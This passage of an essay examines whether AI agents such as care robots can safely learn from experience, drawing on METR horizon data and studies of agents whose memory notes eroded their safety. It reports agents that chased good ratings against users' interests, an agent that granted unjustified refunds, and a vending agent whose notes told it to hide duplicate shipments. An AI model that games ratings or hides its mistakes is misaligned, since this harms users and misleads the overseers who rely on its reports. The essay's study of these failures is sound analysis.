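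Real businesses avoid this problem because their customers can come back, complain and tell their friends. *Safety Report August 2025* (Andon Labs, 2025) describes seven physical vending machines in company offices, and *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that within a year the project had grown into AI-run stores and cafes. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes the company's newest test, in which agents founded 15 real businesses that all lost money. The test lasted roughly as long as the time between the robot's promise and the trip to the garden. That is long enough to see whether an agent delivers an order, but too short for anyone to come to trust it.

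### Long tasks and short lives

People sometimes take the growing length of the tasks that models can finish as a sign that models now have long time horizons. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced METR's measure of this length, which is based on how long tasks take skilled people. A model's horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. In January 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at about 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours (METR, 2026). METR's original chart showed horizons doubling every four months. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated the chart with tasks that take people far longer, and Newsroom America reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially.

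The exact numbers are less certain than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's method and found the doubling time stable to within 10%. But if the human times were consistently off by as much as people usually differ from one another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon measured at 10 hours could be anything from about 4 to 23 hours.

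METR describes a ten-hour horizon as ten hours of human labour that a model can replace with a 50% success rate, not as the time the model spends working, and adds that models are usually much faster than people. An agent might draw up a year's staff rota for the nursing home in twenty minutes. The task is long by human standards, but the agent's involvement ends when it delivers the file. If the rota sends a different stranger to wash the same resident every Tuesday, she lives with the result for a year, and the agent gets no feedback.

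Time alone isn't enough either. A thermostat can run for twenty years without learning anything. An agent can learn from the delayed results of its actions only if it is still there when they arrive, finds out about them, connects them with what it did, and changes in response.

METR's tasks with less clear-cut answers are closer to this. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff found none of them useful. It also reports that newer models such as Opus 5.5 had moved within a year from clearly below the required standard to borderline above it. So models are improving at judgment without having experienced the results of their earlier judgments.

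### Experience that makes an agent less safe

Persistent memory can make an agent less safe, though its supporters tend to assume that more experience will make an agent wiser. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025) tested this with a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent worked through three rounds of ordinary software problems and wrote down the strategies that had worked, while its weights stayed the same. It refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before it had these notes, but only 54.4% with the notes in its context. The share of attacks that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

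In a second experiment, Shao and colleagues gave seven models 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a short history of past actions and their ratings. The models never acted unsafely without the history, but when they had it, leading models repeated what had earned good ratings, against the interests of users or the business, in more than 60% of cases. In one case, an agent whose history showed good ratings for reassurance told a user who had been shot to breathe deeply.

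They also followed one customer-service agent through 100 rounds of simulated interactions. Its conduct was stable until round 60, then suddenly got much worse. The logs showed that shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds produce high ratings. Similarly, if a resident warmly thanked a care robot for letting her skip a painful exercise, it might start offering to let everyone skip theirs.

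These results are limited because Shao and colleagues chose the 40 histories to test whether misleading experience would lead agents astray, the single long run used only ten test questions at a time, and the models date from 2025. But the refund and the shooting show a weakness in learning from one's own past. The agents had plenty of particulars but lacked Aristotle's eye for which ones mattered. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself raised its refusal rate to 66.9%, still far below where it started.

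Agents that retrained their own weights also changed with experience, but more gradually. The safety of small Qwen models declined over 200 steps of training on coding tasks they had set themselves. This can happen even when the tasks contain nothing harmful.

### A steady character or one that learns

A resident who lets a robot lift her relies on it to behave much as it did last week. Fixed weights help with this, and they make testing worthwhile, because a test in January is still some evidence of how the robot will behave in June. But a robot that never changes will keep making the same mistakes with the same people. Its consistency won't comfort the resident if it can't learn that jokes about her forgetfulness have begun to hurt her.

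Promises make the conflict sharper, because they are supposed to hold even if the person who made them changes. Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian nobleman who will inherit a large estate, which he means to give to the peasants. He fears that he will lose his ideals by then, so he signs a document that gives the land away and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he begs her. Learning could similarly change what the robot values. By Thursday it may have concluded from the week's ratings that nurses' requests matter most, and people could hardly rely on a promise that this conclusion could cancel.

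Shao's experiments suggest that it is safer for a robot to learn by storing notes, which people can read and remove, than by changing its weights. A single event can abruptly corrupt the notes, but the researchers could find that event in the logs, and the models behaved safely when they had no memories to consult. Changes to weights were harder to undo. After one small model had trained itself, further safety training raised its share of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%, which was still below its level before the self-training. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different models and tasks.

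In the vending simulation, Grok 4.7 wrote in its own notes, as a policy, that it should hide duplicate shipments. A supervisor could have discovered this policy by reading the notes.

A nursing home could therefore let the robot record facts and promises freely, require a person to approve any note that tells it how to act, and test it on the same cases every month. The home would have to delete bad notes without losing the promises. Checking the notes also intrudes on residents' privacy, because notes detailed enough to help the robot avoid humiliating someone are full of things she would hate anyone to read.
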